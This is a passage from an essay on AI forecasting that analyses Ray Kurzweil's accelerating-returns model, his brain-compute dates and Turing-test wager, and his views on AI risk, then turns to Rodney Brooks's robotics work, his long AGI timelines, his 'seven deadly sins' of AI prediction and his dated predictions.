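In Kurzweil's model, more knowledge (W) gives more powerful computers (V), so V = c₁W, and more powerful computers add to knowledge faster, so dW/dt = c₂V. Combining the two equations gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to its own size, which means W and V both grow exponentially and double at regular intervals. Kurzweil then multiplied the right-hand side of the second equation by spending on computing, which also grows exponentially. This makes the intervals between doublings get shorter and shorter, which he called double exponential growth.

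Kurzweil thought the historical record showed that computing was accelerating. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how much speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He repeated these rates in *Merging of Mind and Machine*, in Scientific American, and added that it had taken 90 years to produce the first $1,000 computer that could carry out a million instructions a second, while a $1,000 computer now gained that much speed every day.

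The weak point in the model is the second equation, which assumes that doubling computing power doubles the rate of discovery, however much people have already discovered. If the easy improvements come first, this assumption overstates the rate of later discoveries. If the rate of discovery were instead proportional to the square root of computing power, knowledge (W) would rise only with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the last. Kurzweil does not discuss this slower case. He considers simple proportionality conservative, since inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. His appendix does consider growth that is more than proportional to W. In that case W reaches infinity on a definite date, a result he rejects because matter and energy are finite.

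I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had the same gap. Kurzweil at least had a century of data showing that improvements in hardware had not slowed, and his forecast depends much more on that data than on the equations.

### From a dollar to a brain

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity so that he could use the price of computing to predict a date for machine intelligence. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's estimate, because Kurzweil counted the activity of every connection, while Moravec estimated how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job.

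He then fitted a curve to his historical data. If S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys in year Y, the curve is:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The extrapolation runs as follows:

1. In 1900 the formula gives one hundred-thousandth of a calculation a second, or a little under one calculation a day.
2. In 1950 it gives about one calculation a second.
3. In 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion.
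4. The brain needs 8 million times as much as that, which is 23 doublings. At one doubling a year, a $1,000 computer matches a brain in 2023.

Extending the same curve, Kurzweil projected that one cent would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2037, and that $1,000 would buy that of ten billion human brains around 2049.

Kurzweil's forecast is fast partly because he assumed that computers would run neural networks. For 2000 and later, he counted the simple calculations that these networks perform, which he reckoned were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought the date forward by about six years. He also pointed out that even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by relatively few years, which is also true of Moravec's calculation.

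By 2005 he had halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does. He estimated 10¹⁹ for one that also reproduces the detailed behaviour of each neuron and connection. The date for a $1,000 brain stayed at about 2023, because halving the target removes only one doubling. The detailed simulation would have added about ten doublings.

Kurzweil's estimate of the growth rate has changed more than his estimate for the brain. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 he had shared as a student at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain per dollar, and he expected another billionfold gain in the next 25 years. That would require computing per dollar to double every ten months. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months,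 which would multiply computing per dollar by about 440,000 in 25 years. His 2024 book also makes three comparisons with earlier dates, from which readers can calculate past doubling times.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 to 2023 | 1.6 trillion times | 19 months |
| 1969 to 2016 | 2.8 billion times | 18 months |
| 2005 to 2023 | 11,200 times | 16 months |

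None of these rates is as fast as the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, and they increase only slightly. If computing per dollar had doubled every year after 2005, a dollar in 2023 would have bought about 260,000 times as much as in 2005. The table shows nearly ordinary exponential growth, and Kurzweil's wording has changed to match. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, but he no longer mentions there that the rate of growth is itself growing. This narrower claim is easier to defend and still remarkable. But at sixteen months per doubling, the 23 doublings from 2000 would take until about 2030.

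### Whether the growth must level off

Critics usually object to extrapolating an exponential trend on the grounds that some resource it depends on always runs out. Kurzweil himself gives the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they reached the limits of food and space. A technology tends to follow the same S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens out.

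Kurzweil accepted that any single way of building computers follows an S-curve, with progress levelling off as the technology nears its limits. He saw Moore's law, the regular shrinking of the transistors on a chip, as one such curve and expected it to end by 2019. But chips were the fifth technology to sustain the exponential growth of computing, after the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 American census and then machines built from relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one technology approached its limits, engineers moved to another, and the successive S-curves formed one long exponential. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes.

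He also denied that computing has an equivalent of the rabbits' food supply. In his view, its growth depends on the tools that earlier growth has produced, together with human ingenuity and changing markets. Matter and energy set a final limit, but he thought computing would not reach it this century.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues that progress must stop because transistors cannot shrink for ever. It is less convincing about why a replacement should be ready when engineers need one, because four successful changes are a short record and nothing in the model ensures that the next will come on time. The next change had not clearly happened by 2024, when Kurzweil still wrote of transistors reaching their physical limits as a future event. The epilogue to *The Singularity is Near* opens with a more modest claim by Gordon Moore: "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever.'"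 *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as treating the law as proof that the Singularity is inevitable. The record gives good reason to expect more growth, but it does not prove that a Singularity must come.

Kurzweil's prediction also depends on cheap computing leading to intelligence. He acknowledged in 2001 that powerful hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he had suggested slicing and scanning preserved brains, or scanning living ones as the technology improved.

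By 2024 Kurzweil could point to a different route, through neural networks with many layers. In 1964 he had visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and tried his Perceptron, which had a single layer of artificial neurons. It recognised printed letters but failed when Kurzweil changed their font or size. Rosenblatt told him that adding layers would fix this, though he had not tested the idea. By the time Rosenblatt died in 1971, Minsky and Seymour Papert had published a book proving what single-layer networks could not do, and most of the funding for neural networks disappeared. Near the end of his life, Minsky told Kurzweil that he regretted the book's influence. Networks with many layers became practical only in the mid-2010s, after computing per dollar had risen nearly three billionfold.

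The story is strong evidence for Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware, because it took half a century for computers to become powerful enough to run a good idea. It also counts against part of his earlier forecast. The recent advances came from networks only roughly modelled on the brain, and researchers did not first have to scan a brain and work out its design.

### Two dates in four books

In his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he worked on in the 1980s and published in 1990, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test beyond reasonable dispute "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He had not yet settled on 2029. He argued that evolution produced the human brain despite working extremely slowly, so the brain, which works much faster, should be able to produce something more intelligent than itself. He ended the book with the prospect of machines that surpass people,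 and later admitted that he had found it difficult to see past that point.

Kurzweil gave the single date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He predicted that in 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under strict conditions, and that in 2029 machines would pass it routinely. In his 2024 book he says that the forecast has been consistent since 1999. It therefore dates from 1999 rather than the late 1980s, when he had only the fifty-year range.

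In 2005 Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date by which a machine should have human-level intelligence, as judged by the Turing test, and put the Singularity at 2045. The Singularity is the point at which people, having merged with their machines, are so much more intelligent that nobody today can picture the result. He borrowed the word as a metaphor and does not expect the rate of change to become infinite. Unlike Vinge, he thinks we can still say useful things about life afterwards, and that people will become intelligent quickly enough to adapt.

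The later date has a weaker basis than the earlier one. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the 2005 argument by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, starts from the claim that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s. The world already spent over $100 billion a year on computing, which at that price would buy 10²⁵ calculations a second, a tenth of Kurzweil's figure for all human brains together. He therefore placed the Singularity later, when machines would be far ahead. AI Impacts concluded that the date comes mostly from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess about how much computing it would take to transform society. That guess could easily be wrong by a large factor, but with growth this fast, the error would again move the date by only some years.

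The two dates are sixteen years apart, so Kurzweil's forecast is less sudden than Good's or Vinge's. He still described a version of the intelligence explosion in the 2001 essay. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than those of his day and thinking a thousand times faster, who could do a millennium's work in a year. They would use it to make themselves even more intelligent. These scientists are people whose brains have become mostly artificial, whereas Good expected machines to redesign themselves and leave people behind.

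### How people would merge with machines

Kurzweil's case for merging with machines starts with how slow biology is. He estimates that brains grew by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years during human evolution. Neurons work at several hundred cycles a second, while electronics run at several billion. He expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to artificial neurons running on distant computers. By then, he thinks, the artificial part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and only the artificial part will keep growing.

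On this view, an AI would extend the person using it, so humans and machines would not be competing. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* interprets his whole career as an attempt to correct the picture of AI as an outside threat, like HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil's plan resembles Minsky's idea of gradually replacing the brain, except that Kurzweil would add to the brain, and the original would come to matter less.

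The law of accelerating returns is little help in predicting when people could merge with machines. Safely connecting a computer to millions of neurons is a problem for surgeons and biologists, and cheaper computing solves only part of it. Kurzweil relies on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, to solve the rest. On his schedule, machines reach human level before most people could merge with them, which affects whether merging would protect anyone.

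### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, the date Kurzweil had predicted. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, agreed to run the wager. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and the winner names a charity to receive the proceeds.

Turing had left the details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published these rules:

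- A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know.
- Each judge chats by text for two hours with each of the three people and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all. The contestants may invent their life stories.
- The computer must persuade at least two of the three judges that it is human.
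- Each judge also ranks the four contestants from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.
- Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

This test is far harder than the five minutes of questions in Turing's forecast. A program can get through five minutes by changing the subject, but two hours with a suspicious judge would expose most tricks. The ranking adds to the difficulty, since a computer that barely convinces the judges may still seem less human than the people it is competing with. The rules also require human judges whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, so they could not ask another AI for help.

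Kurzweil has applied the strict standard even when a looser one would have helped his case. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and published the conversation. He said he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a machine would meet the wager's terms in time. A group of 525 forecasters has put the chance at 85 per cent.

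Kurzweil acknowledged in 2024 that a machine able to pass the test would have to hide much of what it could do, because a computer that solved any mathematical problem instantly would give itself away. By then, he wrote, it would already be far beyond the best people in most fields. Kurzweil could therefore lose the wager even if a machine were more capable than any person, if its makers had not trained it to pretend to be human. Companies that sell AI have little reason to train their products to keep up that pretense for two hours. If Kapor wins, it may be more because companies chose not to build a machine that could pass than because they were unable to.

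### What moved while the dates stood still

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 has grown more demanding. It originally required a machine that converses like a person, which he took to show that it had mastered language and common sense. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his broader claim that AI will "do everything that any human being can do" by then. Such a machine would have to match the best surgeon and the best composer as well as hold a conversation. If it also greatly exceeded the best people in most fields, it would come close to meeting nearly every definition of superintelligence, years before his Singularity.

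Kurzweil would probably say that the two standards are equivalent, because a good enough judge can ask about anything. But a judge cannot test through text chat whether a contestant can fit a pipe or perform surgery. Anyone checking the forecast at the end of 2029 will need to say which standard they are using.

The gain in intelligence that Kurzweil expects by 2045 has fallen. The appendix to his 2005 book has machine intelligence "billions of times more powerful" than biological intelligence before the middle of the century. The blogger Daniel S. Smith quotes a larger figure from the same book, an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions". A quotation in *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a billionfold increase by 2045, and the 2024 book gives a figure of many millions. Some of these figures describe the total intelligence of machines and others what a person gains from merging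 with them, and there is no unit of intelligence for checking any of them. Still, the date did not move when the figure fell from billions to millions, so it evidently does not depend on the figure.

Other people's expectations changed more than Kurzweil's did. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus agreed with his date of 2029, and for a time afterwards they predicted dates as early as 2026. Kurzweil remarked that this put him among the people with slow timelines.

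Kurzweil thinks that people underestimate progress partly because they stop being impressed by whatever a machine has just learned to do. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, said that describing the contents of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine and was at least twenty years away. The next month Google showed a system that could do it, and Poggio then questioned whether the ability amounted to real intelligence. Kurzweil's point is fair, but it treats any later doubt about an achievement as a psychological habit, so no such doubt can count against his view, even though some may be correct.

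### Promise and peril

Kurzweil has never thought the technology was safe. In his 1999 book, he warned that nanotechnology might produce a substance that copied itself until it had consumed everything. But he argued that people already lived with dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, had kept them relatively safe, and could probably do the same again.

Kurzweil was calmer about intelligent machines, even though he expected people to lose control of them. In 2001 he wrote that accelerating progress "will literally get out of our control", and called it an illusion that people had a hand on the plug. He thought the new minds would probably seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed as they were, and would need only a trivial part of their powers to look after them. He gave little reason to expect the machines to do this. They would derive from human designs and carry on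 human civilization, but that would not guarantee that they cared about people. He agreed with the computer scientist Bill Joy about how dangerous the technologies could become, but rejected Joy's call to end some research.

The 2005 book has a chapter on promise and peril. In 2014 Kurzweil published an article in *Time* titled *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. In *Statement from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed. He found the criterion too vague to apply, and he thought companies and countries that agreed to pause might fall far behind those that refused. He also thought a pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy,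 and he believed there were other ways to address the signers' safety concerns.

Kurzweil was more worried in his fullest recent statement, *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), a *Time* article adapted from his 2024 book, than in his earlier ones. He argued that AI is useful for both attack and defence. A drone that takes medicine to a hospital cut off by rain can later carry a bomb to the same hospital. Because superintelligent AI could decide a war, countries have strong reasons to race for it, and in a race they may neglect alignment. He did not think that explanations from the machines would solve the problem. If a program far better than any human Go player explained its moves, even the best player would not fully understand them. He saw more promise in research on getting an AI to report everything relevant that it knows, instead of telling users what they want to hear.

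He still called himself cautiously optimistic. He argued that the market gives companies an incentive to make AI beneficial, because they build it to solve people's problems and have to win their acceptance at each step towards superintelligence. He also expected AI to reflect human values, because it grows out of human society and will eventually be part of people. And he recalled that when he was young, most people around him thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, yet it did not happen.

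Kurzweil's argument from the market is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. Customers can reject a product that visibly fails them, but he also says that people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligent machine's decisions. Some of the customers will be armies, which want the capabilities that worry him. His nuclear comparison is more helpful, since it shows that rival governments can hold back from using a terrible weapon. But nuclear weapons don't make their own plans, and only a few governments have had them. Kurzweil wants the powers of AI to be "broadly distributed" so that their effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. That would make it harder for one country or company to dominate the others, but it would also give many more people drones that can carry either medicine or bombs.

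## Rodney Brooks: gradual change and a distant date

Rodney Brooks formed his views by building robots that had to cross a room without hitting anything, whereas Kurzweil derived his dates from the price of computing. Brooks grew up in South Australia, joined the MIT faculty in 1984, later directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Like Kurzweil, he believes that people are machines and that engineers could in principle build other machines with the same abilities. But he thinks nobody knows how yet, and he expects the world to change so much along the way that such machines will not surprise anyone.

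### Robots without a central model

When Brooks started at MIT there were very few mobile robots, and their designers all assumed that nothing around the robot would move. Brooks recalled in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that such a robot would sense its surroundings, compute for 15 minutes on a mainframe, move a couple of feet and start again. The mainframe built a model of the room and planned a path through it. If somebody walked past during those 15 minutes, the model was out of date.

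Brooks did without the model. He linked sensing to movement in layers, each of which was a simple behaviour that worked by itself:

1. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things. When something comes close, the robot moves away.
2. The next layer makes the robot wander about.
3. A third layer picks out distant places that look reachable and heads for them.

A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles while it explores. The program stores no description of the whole room because the robot can always look again.

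Brooks's first robot of this kind ran on a tiny onboard processor. On the day he switched it on, it wandered around without hitting anything and avoided people who walked up to it. Brooks described the design in "A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot". He recalled on his blog that both reviewers advised against publishing the paper, but that the editor, George Bekey, published it anyway. Kurzweil (2002) noted in *Review of Flesh and Machines* that a later robot, Genghis, produced "animal-like behavior" from a few dozen simple programs running in parallel. In 1989 Brooks and Anita Flynn titled a paper on space robots "Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control". Brooks says that NASA's administrator used a cleaned-up version of that title when he praised the first "faster, cheaper, better" mission to Mars.

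The robots showed that a machine can behave as if it had purposes when none of its parts contains one, so anyone who has built one has good reason to be wary when an onlooker credits it with understanding. Brooks also learned how far the method was from matching a small child. In *Flesh, robots and God*, a February 2002 interview with Salon, he said that vision systems had become good at tracking moving objects and recognising faces. After forty years of research, they still could not do what a two-year-old does, such as tell a cup from a telephone. He was waiting for "two or three young Einsteins", much as John McCarthy had joked to Hans Moravec three decades earlier.

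Moravec had thought that the field was held back mainly by a lack of computing power. On naming objects in pictures, events have supported his view at least as well as Brooks's. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that suitable neural networks had existed for twenty years before 2012, when larger versions of them overtook the older vision programs. That step took persistence from several people rather than the insight of an Einstein. Handling objects has proved harder, and Brooks has been more pessimistic about robot hands than about almost anything else he has made forecasts on.

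### People as machines

In his book *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks wrote that "we are nothing more than a highly ordered collection of biomolecules". If a machine made of biomolecules can think and have emotions, he saw no reason in principle why one made of silicon and steel could not. He presented this as the latest in a series of blows to human pride, after Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe and Darwin placed people among the animals. O'Reilly's hostile chapter "Flesh and Machines: The Mere Assertions of Rodney Brooks" quotes him as resting the claim on a "central tenet" of molecular biology. The criticism has some merit, since a tenet is something biologists assume in order to do their work. But Kurzweil makes the same assumption, so it doesn't explain why he and Brooks disagree about dates.

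Brooks himself was unsure whether people are clever enough to build a robot human. A raccoon has good hands, he told Salon, but nobody thinks it could build a robot raccoon, and people might be in the same position. He also suspected that some undiscovered principle separates living matter from the rest, which he called "the juice" in the book.

Brooks did not expect robots to take over, because he thought engineers would build them one after another over the next 20, 30 or 40 years, decide which traits they liked, and put controls in any that became "uppity". He thought a fiendish genius building a dangerous robot alone was about as likely as somebody building a 747 in his backyard. That comparison does not rule out a large company, which can build a 747. He also expected people to put the same technology into their own bodies. Tens of thousands already had cochlear implants connected to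 their nerves, and Brooks told his children that their own children would rebel by getting wireless internet implants. He was more doubtful about copying a mind into a computer, which he did not expect within the next three or four hundred years.

Kurzweil reviewed the book for *Wired* and liked it. He praised its replies to philosophers and scientists who thought that machine intelligence was impossible, among them Hubert Dreyfus. The two men also agreed that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. They parted over what else a thinking machine would need. According to Kurzweil, Brooks had made three complaints about his forecasts:

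- They contained no prescription for the software of intelligence. Kurzweil repeated that it would come from studying the brain, a source of ideas that Brooks hardly discussed.
- They neglected the bath of hormones and neurotransmitters in which neurons work. Kurzweil replied that these carry little information and are easier to model than the neurons.
- They neglected the body, which limits what a mind does and gives it experiences that are not computation. Kurzweil replied that a roboticist, of all people, should know that engineers can supply a body, and that a virtual body might also do.

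Kurzweil thought that science already knew some of the principles that made up "the juice", such as self-organisation and massive parallelism, and would learn the rest from the brain. Neither man had conclusive evidence. The networks that later learned to handle images and language were only loosely brainlike, had no body and did not rely on any new principle of life. Their success fits poorly with both theories, and more so with Brooks's, because his gave a reason to expect delay.

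### "A period, not an event"

On 8 September 2007 Brooks gave the keynote at the second Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted to ensure that any machine more intelligent than people would be friendly to them. He was speaking to an audience with short timelines. Kurzweil, who appeared by video link, expected such machines before 2030, and the entrepreneur Peter Voss expected them in less than ten years and "quite likely in less than five", as Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

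In his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", Brooks asked the audience to imagine the Parisians who saw the first hot air balloon in 1783. According to Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Brooks's point was that they had no basis for predicting aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks also said that films make the mistake of adding one new thing to today's world and leaving the rest unchanged. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007) quotes his conclusion that the world will already be different by the time general intelligence arrives, followed by his remark "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'."

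Brooks considered several ways machine superintelligence might arrive. Adapting an old comparison, he likened an AI emerging by accident to somebody accidentally building a 747 in a back yard. He raised the possibility that a superior machine might regard people as people regard chipmunks. He also questioned again whether people were intelligent enough to build one. If they did, he said, many of them would by then have brain implants, so there might be no clear "us" for the machines to oppose.

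Brooks was more worried about a nearer danger, the military use of robots. iRobot had about a thousand PackBots in military service, mostly for bomb disposal, and he stressed that none carried guns. He thought governments should immediately use the Geneva Conventions to address whether robots may choose their own targets. When a questioner asked whether it was wise to develop AI for the American government, he answered that scientists had faced that problem since Leonardo da Vinci. goatchurch took this as evasion by a man with robots to sell. It may have been, but Brooks was also asking for a treaty on robot weapons, so he was not simply protecting his sales.

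The talk also shows a Brooks who was quite willing to extrapolate. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, records a formula for how many gigabytes of storage a $400 iPod would have in a given year:

gigabytes = 10 × 2^(year − 2003)

Brooks said that on that curve an iPod would hold the Library of Congress by 2013 and every film ever made by 2020. He applied the same reasoning to robots. In 1978 a robot cart took six hours to travel 20 metres on its own. A driverless car called Stanley later completed a long desert race in about the same time, so the distance robots could travel in that time had doubled every two years.

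He turned the talk's main idea into an essay the following June. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), part of the same IEEE Spectrum report on the singularity to which Vinge contributed, he wrote that no technological "big bang" would bring an AGI to life. Machines would become more intelligent generation by generation, driven by the usual economic and social forces, until some had "cognition and consciousness recognizably similar to our own". He strongly suspected that this would not happen before 2030. Any true AGI, he thought, would need four abilities:

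- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

A machine with all four "may take 10 years, or it may take 100". Brooks thought it would require fundamental breakthroughs, and that computation might even be the wrong way to think about what a brain does. Vinge conceded in the same issue that a deep mistake about the nature of thought could be a "showstopper", but said that the research that might lead to the singularity covered much more than formal computation.

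Brooks was not afraid because he thought people "will always be a step ahead" of their machines, since they will put the same technology into their own heads and bodies. This is nearly Kurzweil's position, and it has the same problem: the machines may arrive before the implants do. Brooks later became a leading critic of people who forget how slowly physical technology spreads, and his criticism applies to implants as much as to cars.

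### Relax for a few hundred years

By 2014, prominent people in technology, mostly from outside AI, had begun to warn in the press about malevolent machines. Brooks answered, "relax. Chill." In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about anyone developing malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, there might be an AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, and that robots with that AI would be useful tools but would probably not be aware of people in any serious way.

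He reasoned from what machines of the time could and could not do. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could sort pictures of cats from other pictures. It gave a machine no grasp of what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it did not supply goals. A machine that set out to harm people would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools good enough to beat people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. (Whether a machine needs bad intentions to do harm is a separate dispute, and Wiener's bottle factory suggests that it does not.)

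Brooks cited his own products as evidence. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, slows down near furniture and backs away from stairs. When an acoustic sensor picks up dirt rattling in the airflow, it circles until the rattling stops. Yet it cannot distinguish a person from a chair, and it has no understanding that people make the dirt or that houses exist. Baxter, a factory robot from his next company, Rethink Robotics, stops when it bumps into someone but does not connect that person with the one who trained it.

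Brooks did not think that faster computers would close the gap. He pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before researchers landed one on a branch as a bird does, and that they succeeded by working out the mathematics of stalling. Doug Lenat and his team had spent twenty years writing down millions of common-sense facts in a project called Cyc, but no AI system had learned to make much use of them. Before discussing the simulation of a human brain, Brooks asked to see a simulated worm that did everything a real worm does. He thought that building a machine capable of malevolence would be harder than any of this and would take, "most likely, centuries", and he called worrying about it now "an immense waste of time".

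The aircraft example counts against Brooks's argument. Aircraft became powerful and dangerous without matching birds at everything birds do well. They flew faster and farther than any bird, and carried bombs, long before any of them could perch. A machine might likewise outdo people at planning or persuasion while still being unable to tell who dropped the crumbs.

Brooks also undercut his own date. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that forecasters tended to put the event 15 to 25 years away. He took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess", and he called the time scale of AI a completely open question. If so, his "centuries" is also a guess. Someone who doesn't know the date has to allow some chance that it is close. Whether to prepare then depends on how large that chance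 is and how long preparation would take, and Brooks considered neither.

### Two answers to different questions

In June 2017, IEEE Spectrum asked Kurzweil, Brooks and several others the same questions for *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*. Asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, Kurzweil said that by 2029 they would match people in the areas where people were still ahead, then quickly exceed them. Brooks said "well over 100 years" and perhaps many hundreds. He expected machines with the intelligence and consciousness of a dog in 50 to 100 years, though with a poor sense of smell. He added that Kurzweil would not live to see human-level machines and, despite his wishes, would die within a few decades like everyone else.

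Brooks and Kurzweil disagreed partly because they defined the goal differently. Before answering, Brooks rewrote the question to ask about machines "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans". Kurzweil did not mention consciousness in his answer. If a machine outperformed every human professional but nobody could tell whether it was conscious, it would meet Kurzweil's definition and could still be consistent with Brooks's prediction. Brooks also doubted the abilities themselves, so the definitions do not explain the whole disagreement.

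Kurzweil and Brooks differed more in their reasons than in how worried they were about AI. Kurzweil thought the best way to keep AI safe was to merge with it. Brooks had "no qualms at all". He thought the world would change so much in a hundred years that nobody could picture it, and that worrying "in the face of zero facts" was a parlour game. He no longer mentioned merging with AI as a protection.

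### Seven mistakes in predicting AI

That September Brooks published his fullest account of why he thought other forecasters went wrong. He posted it on his blog as *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017) and adapted it for a magazine as MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Mistaken predictions, he wrote, make people fear things that are not going to happen, from mass unemployment to an AI that might try to destroy them. He listed these errors:

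1. Overestimating and underestimating. Roy Amara, a co-founder of the Institute for the Future, observed that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The American military began launching GPS satellites in 1978, nearly cancelled the programme several times and first used it in combat in 1991. Now it helps to synchronise the power grid.
2. Imagining magic. If somebody handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he would have no idea how it worked and so no idea of its limits. He might suppose that it never needed charging, or that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people talk about AGI in this way, and that no evidence can refute them.
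3. Confusing performance with competence. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say whether a Frisbee is edible. A program that writes the same caption may know nothing else about it.
4. Suitcase words. Minsky used this phrase for words that carry many meanings. "Learning" covers both learning to use chopsticks and learning a tune, so a headline about machine learning leads readers to imagine something like a child's progress.
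5. Exponentials. A quantity that has doubled regularly may stop when it meets a physical limit or when nobody will pay for more.
6. Hollywood scenarios. People picture a superintelligence turning up in today's world, but many lesser machines would come before it. Before evil machines there would be less belligerent ones, and before those, merely grumpy and annoying ones.
7. Speed of deployment. Online software changes within hours, but equipment stays in use for decades. Brooks had seen factories still running programs on Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990.

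His example of the fifth error was the storage in an iPod, the same curve he had used in earnest ten years before. It had doubled almost every year up to 2007, when $400 bought 160 gigabytes. By 2017 the curve implied 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone, at a much higher price, had 256. Buyers had no use for more storage once a device could hold all of a reasonable person's music and photographs. Brooks says he used to show these figures to sponsors when he was raising money for his laboratory. Kurzweil's model leaves out the possibility that demand will stop growing while the technology can still improve. Demand for intelligence may not have a similar limit, since a company that could hire more good engineers at a falling price would probably keep hiring.

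Some of the other examples are out of date. Brooks wrote that image-labelling computers had "no chance" of answering questions about Frisbees, and that each new problem needed its own training data and specially built software. In 2026 a single chatbot can label the photograph and answer the questions. The warning in the third error still holds, since a program that passes a bar exam may fail at something any lawyer finds easy. But a forecaster who assumed that systems would stay as narrow as they were in 2017 would have been misled.

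Brooks's list of errors is most effective against people who infer a date from a demonstration. Showing that their reasoning is bad removes one reason to expect AGI soon, but it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive late. His complaint about magic has a similar weakness. Brooks is right that "Nothing in the universe is without limit", but the limit on machine intelligence could be far above human level. In discussing the sixth error, he describes a comforting sequence in which every dangerous machine has a cruder predecessor that misbehaves openly. This gives people a chance to learn if the steps are far enough apart and people act on what they see.

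Brooks now said of AGI that "we have no idea whether it can even exist", but added that he would like it to. That wish had always been his reason for working in robotics.

### The table of 1 January 2018

On New Year's Day 2018, Brooks published dated predictions of his own in *My Dated Predictions* (2018), which most critics of forecasts avoid doing. Brooks (2022) explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that hype about robots, driverless cars and space travel had persuaded people that truck drivers would soon lose their jobs and that settlers would soon be safe on Mars. He promised to review his predictions every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. These are his main predictions about AI and robots, as Brooks (2026) reprinted them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

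| Prediction | Date |
|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 |
| A conversational program that keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| A robot that can find its way around almost any American home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 |
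| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
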